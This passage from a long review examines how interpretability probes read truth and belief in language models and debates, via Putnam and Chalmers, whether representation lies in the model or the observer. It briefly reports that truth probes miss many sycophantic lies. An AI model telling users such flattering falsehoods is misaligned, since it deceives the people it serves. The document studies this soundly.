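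The definition of the weighted cosine partly explains the close fit. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must do well too. The measure gives good reason not to read much into ordinary cosines, but an observer can't use it to predict transfer to a domain they have no labels for.

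Some of the differences come from the model's training. For Llama-70B, probes trained on ordinary truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. A mapping fitted to the base model may therefore work less well after further training.

### Drift during a conversation

A single conversation can be enough to reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions, each with both possible answers. The researchers trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, and computed a margin

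Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive if the probe mostly ranks factual answers higher.

The first probe failed an easy test. The margin became negative after a prompt that declared it "opposite day" and gave two examples of inverted answers. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions, labelled by the real facts, to the training data so that the new probe could not rely on the expected answer.

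They then inserted finished conversations into the model's context, as though the model had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. After both, the new probe still ranked the factual answers to basic science questions higher. But on questions about the conversation's topic, the margin became negative, meaning the probe ranked the non-factual answers higher. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

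The old direction still worked for general facts, which doesn't fit the idea that the model moved its code for truth to another direction. The probe could also have been correctly tracking a change in the model's beliefs, but in a scripted argument between two models, its readings went back and forth as the model took each side in turn, which would be odd for a belief. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. The direction would then encode something like "true according to the current speaker", which coincides with truth when the speaker is an ordinary assistant.

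The results from stories support this. The readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. So strange claims in the context aren't enough to change the readings. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, though, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed the model towards answering "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, it pushed the model towards "yes" both before and after the consciousness conversation. An observer who had tested only that conversation would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the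 intervention was stable.

### Changing the labels or the prompt

Observers also have to decide how to label statements that are neither true nor false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters for 21 models. Some statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A probe normally learned to classify both kinds as "not true". The researchers then relabelled one group as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer recognised.

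Few verdicts changed, with a typical loss below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for definitions. Prompting had much larger effects. When the researchers put 100 of the statements with invented names into the prompt and asked about a true statement, the median model no longer answered "true" as it had before in about half of the cases for cities, and in 49% to 67% for definitions. Statements from fiction had less effect, changing the answer in 17% to 34% of cases.

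Relabelling changes only the observer's probe and leaves the model's hidden states unchanged, whereas a prompt changes what the model computes. These results therefore don't show that models have stable beliefs and unstable behaviour. For a fair comparison, the observer would have to apply a fixed probe to hidden states computed after the 100 statements.

The small losses are still useful evidence that one arbitrary choice of labels matters little. But the researchers measured changes only on true statements. Relabelling extra statements as true may make a probe more likely to classify any statement as true, and a probe that classified every statement as true would show no loss on this test. Measuring the probe's errors on false statements would show whether relabelling had this effect.

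### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* offers four standards for judging these findings: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Probes for truth do best on the accuracy standard, which applies only to statements where the model should have true beliefs and the observer knows the answer. This excludes most of philosophy and economics. Ying and colleagues' probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on.

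Coherence also requires a mapping to give paraphrases the same reading. The 2023 probes clearly failed the coherence standard on negation, and the two-dimensional subspace fixes at least that failure.

The results on uniformity are worse. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* counts a truth direction that flips with the subject as two decoding schemes, so a direction that flips for chakras but not for physics is not uniform. A more complicated scheme could still be uniform if the observer knew in advance where to look for each belief. In Othello-GPT, an observer who thinks in colours can work out from whose turn it is when to reverse the probe's vector, but nobody has a comparable rule for when a conversation reverses a truth direction.

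It is hard to test whether a model uses a representation of truth, because true beliefs help a model whether it is lying or being honest. An intervention that makes it believe falsehoods should make it worse at whatever it is doing, but the observer often doesn't know what that is. The test is easier when the model's only task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* tested this case by altering the supposed truth representations and checking whether the model's judgements changed. The small and mixed effects on factual questions in Llama-8B are weaker evidence.

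*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* leaves open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time, though it suggests that some of them should generally not change in response to new information. The chakra conversation gave the model no good reason to change its answers, so the reversal is evidence against belief there. For basic science, both the answers and the readings mostly stayed the same. These results are stronger evidence for the modest claim that some models represent truth for simple facts in ordinary contexts than for a general claim about what models believe.

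### What stays the same under paraphrase

An observer can also start from stability and look for directions that have it. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, rewrote prompts in two ways, either keeping the meaning or changing it, and recorded how far the hidden state moved each time. They then looked for directions v with a large ratio

λ(v) = (vᵀ S_change v) / (vᵀ S_keep v)

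where S_change and S_keep are the average outer products of the movements with themselves. If changes in meaning move the state along v by a mean square of 4, and paraphrases by only 0.1, the ratio is 40.

Dasgupta and colleagues report that such directions appear at particular depths in the models they studied, and that intervening on them affects the output. Changes in meaning moved the state mostly outside the subspace associated with paraphrase. This suggests that models separate a sentence's meaning from its wording, and that a mapping restricted to the stable directions would be more likely to keep working when the wording changes.

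This kind of search has a statistical problem, because ten paraphrases can move a hidden state along at most ten independent directions. In a state with 4,096 numbers, at least 4,086 independent directions will show no movement. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite, but this can't show whether an eleventh paraphrase would move the state along these directions. Even a random movement would lie almost entirely along them. The directions therefore need testing on new paraphrases and against random movements.

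Stability under paraphrase also doesn't show which variable a direction tracks, because a direction could separate sentences by topic, tone or truth and be equally stable in each case. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) instead measures stability for particular items. It uses 76,766 queries about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems to test, in 16 models, whether each item keeps a recognisable internal state and whether the relations between items stay the same. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a change of format could move all the states together, which would preserve their relations but could make each state harder to recognise.

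### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that mappings often disappoint because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- Observations can show that hidden states predict refusal. They do not show that the model uses those states to decide.
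- Interventions can show that changing the states changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. They do not show that this is the only mechanism, or that it will work on a new kind of attack.
- Counterfactual evidence concerns a single case, such as a harmful request that the model granted. It can show that a particular change would have made the model refuse that request.

Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". They often treat such verbs as making a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use them more loosely. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

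They also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. An observer can run a network again on the same prompt, change one activation and see what the output would have been. Claims about a named variable are harder to verify. For example, whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful depends on which activations count as recognition and on what else stays fixed. In the two circuits for comparing pairs, holding B₂ fixed and holding D₂ fixed gave opposite answers to such a question.

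None of the three levels guarantees that a result carries over to new prompts. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which explanations their data cannot distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover sentiment alone, and the observer should expect the mapping to fail on prompts where they vary separately. Researchers have to settle less to detect a concept than to steer it, and they have to settle the most to edit a single piece of knowledge, because editing requires isolating individual elements of the representation.

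Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work there but fail at the real goal. They are replying to some researchers who would rather set aside what a model represents and judge methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. For example, a team that wants only a working lie detector could choose one of the truth probes for its nearly perfect scores on ordinary statements, but it would miss most sycophantic lies.

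## Whether representation is in the model or in the observer's description

Researchers who set aside the question of what a model represents also avoid an old problem in philosophy. An observer with enough freedom in choosing a mapping can describe almost any object as performing almost any computation. If so, it is hard to see how the computation, or any representation that depends on it, could belong to the object.

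### A rock that implements a machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument in detail and replies to it.

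Take a warning light with three states. ON leads to OFF, OFF leads to ON, and TEST leads to ON. To find this machine in a rock between 12:00 and 12:04, an observer reasons as follows:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly.
2. The states it passes through in each of the four minutes therefore form four groups that do not overlap, s₁ to s₄.
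3. Let "s₁ or s₃" stand for ON, and "s₂ or s₄" for OFF.
4. The rock then goes through ON, OFF, ON, OFF, just as the light does when it starts in ON.
5. Given the rock's surroundings, the laws of physics determined each change, so each state caused the next.

The rock therefore implements the light, and the same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. John Searle similarly argued in the early 1990s that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

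Putnam argued against the idea that having a mind means implementing the right computation, since a rock would then have a mind. The same argument applies to representation. If a state represents the carry because of its place in an algorithm, and rocks implement that algorithm too, then rocks represent the carry.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only a single run. An implementation also has to satisfy counterfactuals, claims about what the object would have done in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone into a state that the mapping doesn't include. An implementation of the light also needs a physical state for TEST that leads to ON, and the mapping has none.

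A slightly more complicated object meets this demand. Suppose it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone puts it. The observer can then label each combination of clock reading and dial position:

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ON | TEST |
| 2 | OFF | ON |
| 3 | ON | OFF |
| 4 | OFF | ON |

Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, as long as the clock doesn't run out of readings. Whichever combination of clock and dial readings the object starts from, it moves to one labeled with the automaton's next state. He concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

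Inputs make the task harder, because the automaton's next state depends on them and a clock's does not. But an object can also keep a record of its inputs, so that each possible sequence leaves it in a different state. The observer can work out which state the automaton would be in after each sequence and label the record accordingly. Any object with such a record, a dial and the right outputs then implements the automaton. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If someone adds a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, it implements the second.

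Chalmers therefore adds a condition on components, using what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of values, like the squares on a tape. To implement it, an object needs a separate physical region for each item in the list, and the automaton's rules have to hold for every combination of values. An input memory in each region is no longer enough, because the next value in one region usually depends on the values in others. Each region would have to record the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No realistic object could store records that long, so few objects implement a complex automaton of this kind.

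Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on one run. Chalmers had already granted that a rock can match a trace, but denied that this amounts to implementing the automaton. With a language model, an observer can look beyond the trace by running the model again on other prompts or with altered hidden states.

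### Which part of the reply the theorem threatens

Geiger and colleagues describe the 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues, on unrestricted alignment maps, as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It is stronger because it meets most of Chalmers's requirements. The algorithm's predictions hold under every interchange intervention, not just in a single run, and each variable has its own coordinates, which the observer can set separately. The theorem does not meet the requirement that each component have its own physical region, because an alignment map can compute every new coordinate from all the neurons in a layer.

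Chalmers (1996) considered whether an observer's mapping could supply components that an object lacks. Suppose an object implements a machine with four unstructured states, 1 to 4. An observer can describe it as having two components, the first "on" in states 1 and 2 and the second "on" in states 1 and 3. All four combinations of on and off then occur, though no part of the object corresponds to either component. Chalmers concluded that if an "arbitrary global mapping" may set the value of each component, requiring the object to have components places no further constraint on it.

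The theorem assumes that different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer, which serves the same purpose as the input memory. In theory, it avoids the explosion in size because a single real number can take a different value for every possible text. Rounding brings back a milder version of the problem. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, enough to distinguish all 8,100 addition problems with two two-digit numbers but not all 810,000 with two three-digit numbers.

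An observer could restore Chalmers's condition by swapping only groups of neurons, and the theorem would no longer apply. But this would also exclude the network that compares pairs, whose variables Geiger and colleagues could find only after a rotation. Chalmers suspected that his condition was too strict. A computer with virtual memory may keep a variable in different places at different times, and we would still want to say it has the variable. He left open how far one could relax the condition, but the theorem shows that allowing every invertible map of a layer goes too far.

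Chalmers also suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, instead of a long list of unrelated ones. This would probably exclude the map in the proof, which is essentially a table, but he did not say how to define uniformity. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that the older triviality arguments fail for reasons of computational complexity. One such reason would be that the observer has to run the algorithm to write the mapping, so the rock contributes nothing to the answer. This is a good reason to doubt that the rock runs the algorithm, but it is less decisive for a trained network, where the mapping may do part of the computation and the network the rest.

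### Representation as a causal role

A realist can respond by saying more about what a representation has to do. Yetman proposes that an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if

1. R carries information about z;
2. the system can exploit this information;
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z;
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are all necessary. A street map of Toronto shows what they exclude. Someone can use the map to soak up spilled milk, but this doesn't exploit its information about streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because a driver using the map does nothing that depends on that information.

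The best argument that representation is in the model comes from interventions. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The feature was most active only when the bridge was present, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This would have happened whatever the researchers had named the feature, or if they had not named it at all.

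Not every intervention is good evidence, though. Ten times the maximum is far outside the natural range, so this experiment alone is weak evidence of how Claude ordinarily uses the feature. A parasite feature also changes a model's answers systematically. The realist can use the fourth condition to exclude the supposed carry in Llama, since Llama still added almost perfectly after the researchers erased the carry. But to apply this condition in general, the observer has to specify the mechanism's parts, and the two circuits for comparing pairs showed that different choices of variables can lead to different conclusions about what causes what. The realist therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of variables, and the four conditions do not provide one.

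### The problem of error

Causal accounts also have difficulty explaining error. The simplest such account holds that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Landau and Keren recall an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which he called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The account then implies that the state represents "dog or horse in poor light", and so correctly represents what the person sees even when it is a horse.

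Causal abstraction has a similar problem, because an observer can define a variable that includes the network's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 81 of the 8,100 two-digit sums wrong, each time because the state the observer reads as the carry has the wrong value. The school method of addition then matches the model's answers on 99% of the sums, but a version that uses the network's carry value on those 81 sums matches all of them. To count the 81 cases as errors, the observer has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse, and the causal facts about the network give no reason to prefer it.

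Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that simpler algorithms may predict better helps only in some cases. The two algorithms give different answers only on the 81 sums, so the observer might learn which predicts better by asking for those sums in a new wording, or after further training. If the model now gets them right, the ordinary carry predicted better. If it gets them wrong again, the doctored carry did, but most people would still say that the model has these sums wrong, just as someone who always thinks that 7 times 8 is 54 is wrong even though the mistake is predictable.

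Geiger and colleagues also mention that a larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. That would be a better reason to speak of misrepresentation, but it depends on the larger system as well as the network.

### Content from function or history

Teleosemantic theories explain error by what a state is for. In the classical version, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what evolution gave it the function of indicating. If evolution preserved a state because it helped animals respond to dogs, the state is in error when a horse triggers it.

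Training, like evolution, keeps what works. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the argument that training is a form of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training meets the teleosemantic condition. This gives the observer a reason to reject the doctored carry. Training favoured weights that led to correct sums and would have penalised weights that produced the 81 wrong answers, so producing those answers can hardly be part of the state's function.

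This is probably the best available account of error, and it also handles some other cases well. On this account, a network with random weights represents nothing because it has no history of selection, even if a powerful alignment map scores high on it. A parasite feature doesn't count as a representation either, because training never selected the link between its two directions.

The standard objection is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman's brain works like the original's but has no history. Nicholas Shea, as Landau and Keren summarise his view, accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. Suppose that chance produced a network with the same weights as Llama, and that it was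 never trained further. On Shea's view its states would apparently never acquire content, though it would answer every prompt as Llama does. An observer who wants to predict or control the network does not need to know whether its states have content.

A model's training history may also leave it unclear what a state represents. Language models learn from text that contains many common mistakes. If a state helped a model predict what people write about a disputed subject, its function could be to track the truth or to track common opinion. If the two nearly always agreed in the training data, training would have favored both kinds of tracking almost equally.

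### Mappings that predict new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm, since an observer can use even a strange translation that passes every test to control the network in the algorithm's terms. Explaining the network is harder, because researchers rarely want to explain only a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They have seen only a small part of a model's behaviour, and they want to know what it will do after further training. Many tasks, such as summarising a text, have no exact definition. A good explanation therefore has to predict the model's behaviour in cases the observer has not yet tested.

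This makes the choice between mappings an empirical matter. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used linear maps to find variables inside models and then predicted how the models would behave on variants of a task. For example, the task might be to determine whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not undermine this approach, because it guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

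This position makes representation depend on what people want to know. A team that wants to predict answers to reworded questions may end up with a different mapping from a team that wants to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues seem comfortable with this and expect suitable restrictions on mappings to vary between tasks and between brains and machines. Representation is still partly objective, because once a team has decided what to predict, the network determines which mappings succeed.

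A more serious difficulty is explaining why some mappings predict better than others. Geiger and colleagues expect a mapping to succeed when the algorithm's variables correspond to states "native" to how the system works, and to fail when the states are foreign to it. This seems right, but it comes close to the realist's claim that some variables really belong to the network. Calling a state native helps explain a mapping's success only if there is a test for being native other than successful prediction, and any such test would also be a test for representation.

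### Patterns and glosses

Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs or representations if describing it that way works well enough. Daniel Dennett made this idea more precise in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing it in full, even if the pattern has exceptions.

The model with 81 wrong sums gives answers from 20 to 198, and listing all 8,100 answers takes about 60,600 bits. The observer can instead write down the school method and specify which sums get the wrong carry, which takes a short program plus about 650 bits for the exceptions. The school method is therefore a real pattern in the answers, even though it is imperfect and other patterns may fit equally well.

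On this account, the claim that the model performs addition has an objective basis even if nothing inside the model looks like addition. But this doesn't solve the problem of error, because listing the 81 sums as mistakes takes the same 650 bits as writing them into the doctored algorithm. For beliefs and desires, a model's outputs also might not be stable enough to support a short description. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether the outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and find the evidence inconclusive.

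Frances Egan's account is more deflationary. Wu (2026) summarises it in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* as the view that claims about content are posits of a theory and do not describe properties that internal states have by themselves. This view is appealing for Othello-GPT, where an observer can speak of black discs when explaining a position to a player and of "my" discs when describing a linear probe. If both descriptions present the same computation for different purposes, nobody has to decide which kind of disc the network really represents.

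Wu replies that this leaves out what makes a system eligible for such an interpretation. An observer can also describe a rock as representing a carry, and a deflationist presumably wants to exclude this. The natural answer is that the network really performs the computation and the rock does not, but then the deflationist needs a restriction on mappings as much as the realist does. In a related dispute about computation itself, *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, whose author also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accuses Egan of confusing the computational model with the system it describes, which she denies.

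### The mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, gives the observer the largest role. He argues that physical processes are continuous, and that symbols exist only once a conscious agent, the mapmaker, has divided these processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Computation is therefore a description that depends on the mapmaker. His main conclusion is that a program cannot produce experience by manipulating symbols, because there are no symbols until someone with experience has defined them. He allows that an artificial system could still be conscious because of its physical constitution.

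What an electronic gate computes can depend on how an observer reads its voltages. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes AND if high means 1 and low means 0, but OR if the meanings are reversed. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct.

But the observer's freedom is limited, because no relabelling of the voltages makes this gate compute XOR. Chalmers made this point against Searle, arguing that observers can choose among several true descriptions of a system, but the system determines which descriptions are true. The division between high and low also depends on the circuit, because later gates respond in nearly the same way to all voltages well above a threshold. Similarly, Llama's behaviour determined the boundaries between regions of the plane described in *Parasite Features*. The answer stayed the same in one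 region and changed by 10 in others.

A defender of Lerchner could answer that such regions are not yet symbols, because a symbol has to mean something to someone. The disagreement is then about whether meaning requires experience. Experiments on mappings cannot settle that question, but they can show which regions exist and the effects of moving a hidden state between them.

Replies to Lerchner are divided. *Computation enables action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises some of his concepts but argues that ruling out machine consciousness is absurd because biological brains aren't magical. This point alone doesn't refute him, because he doesn't claim that only biological systems can be conscious. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts his argument in full and adds three conditions on what can be a mapmaker, but doesn't help settle the disputed premise that symbols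 need a mapmaker.

### Using a representation and acquiring one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks what more we can infer about what a model can do once an observer has shown, by whatever standard, that it represents something. Wu grants that the representation has content and affects the model's behaviour.

In Wu's main example, two systems have the same correct map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. Both can find routes that nobody has asked for. They then receive reports about a new network, covering all 15 possible connections between six locations. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps the old one. Questions about the old network could not have revealed this difference, because both systems answer all of them the same way.

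A similar gap separates learning from a description and learning from examples. Wu imagines a device that can install any of six classification rules when someone states the rule in full, and then apply it without error. The same device may be unable to work out which rule is correct from labelled examples, even if the examples rule out the other five. Wu summarises these distinctions in a table with five rows, given here in slightly simpler words:

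| What the evidence establishes | What it supports | What needs further support |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, with effects on its behaviour | Recognising it across the variations covered | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| It applies a rule or structure by a procedure that is known to work | Classification and inference in untested cases | Discovering or reconstructing the rule or structure |
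| It repeatedly acquires representations from complete descriptions | Acquiring and applying them when it gets a description | Acquiring them from examples |
| It repeatedly acquires representations from sufficient observations | Learning from observations of that kind | Choosing informative observations by itself |
| It retains and reuses what it has acquired across certain interruptions | Retention under those conditions | Longer or broader accumulation |

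The rows are kinds of evidence, not successive stages. A system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make good maps but lose them whenever its memory is cleared.

The experiments on Othello-GPT belong in the second row. They support the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took them as evidence that language models build world models, and Wu accepts this as a description of what the network does with the board. This does not imply that the trained network could learn another game's rules from examples. Similarly, a model that really carried the 1 when adding could add numbers it had never seen and still be unable to work out from a few examples how to add in base 8.

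Wu's framework has no criterion for when a mapping is good enough to establish a representation. It is compatible with most theories of content, though a proponent of a theory on which representation requires extra abilities would have to show that the system has them. The practical advice for observers is to report how the system got the rule it uses, because "the model learned the concept" could mean that someone stated the rule in the prompt, that the model inferred it from examples, or that it acquired the rule in training and can no longer acquire others.

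### When two good mappings disagree

If two mappings predict different outputs for the same edit to a network, the observer can make the edit and reject at least one of them. This is consistent with all the positions described above, since even an observer who supplies the mapping can be wrong about what a physical system will do. Cases where both mappings pass every test are harder.

One circuit for comparing pairs stores its answer in D₂ and never reads D₁. An observer who describes the circuit using D₁ and D₂ concludes that the answer doesn't depend on whether the first pair matches, but an observer who translates these variables into B₁ and B₂ concludes that it does.

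A causal-role realist would probably agree with the first observer. D₁ carries information about the first pair but plays no part in producing the answer, so it fails Yetman's fourth condition. This verdict depends on treating the stored values as the circuit's real parts, much as Chalmers's condition on regions does. That approach is harder to apply to a trained network that spreads each variable over many neurons. Theories based on function give the same verdict because D₁ never contributed to a correct answer, so selection for correct answers could not have given it a function.

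Geiger and colleagues would compare the two descriptions on new cases. If the circuit were part of a larger system that had to learn the task again with arrows instead of faces, the description with B₁ and B₂ suggests that it could keep both its comparison of the first pair and its final step, while the description with D₁ and D₂ suggests that it would have to relearn all of D₂. The description that predicts the outcome better explains more. If they predict equally well in every case that matters to the researchers, there is no further reason to choose between them.

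For an interpretivist, both observers may have found real patterns, and there need not be a further fact about which pattern is right. On Egan's view, the better description can depend on the question. Someone repairing the circuit would want to know about D₂, while someone teaching the task might prefer B₁ and B₂. On Lerchner's view, neither set of variables exists in the circuit until an observer defines it, so the two observers disagree no more than two people do when one reads a gate as AND and the other reads the same gate as OR.

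Even a strict theory of implementation would leave some of these cases open. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block Putnam's conclusion still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this, and suggests that if a single computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, we should ascribe each mind to the computer together with the corresponding automaton. We could likewise ascribe representation to a network together with an algorithm it implements. Two observers could then make different claims about the same network without contradicting each other, and each claim could still be false.
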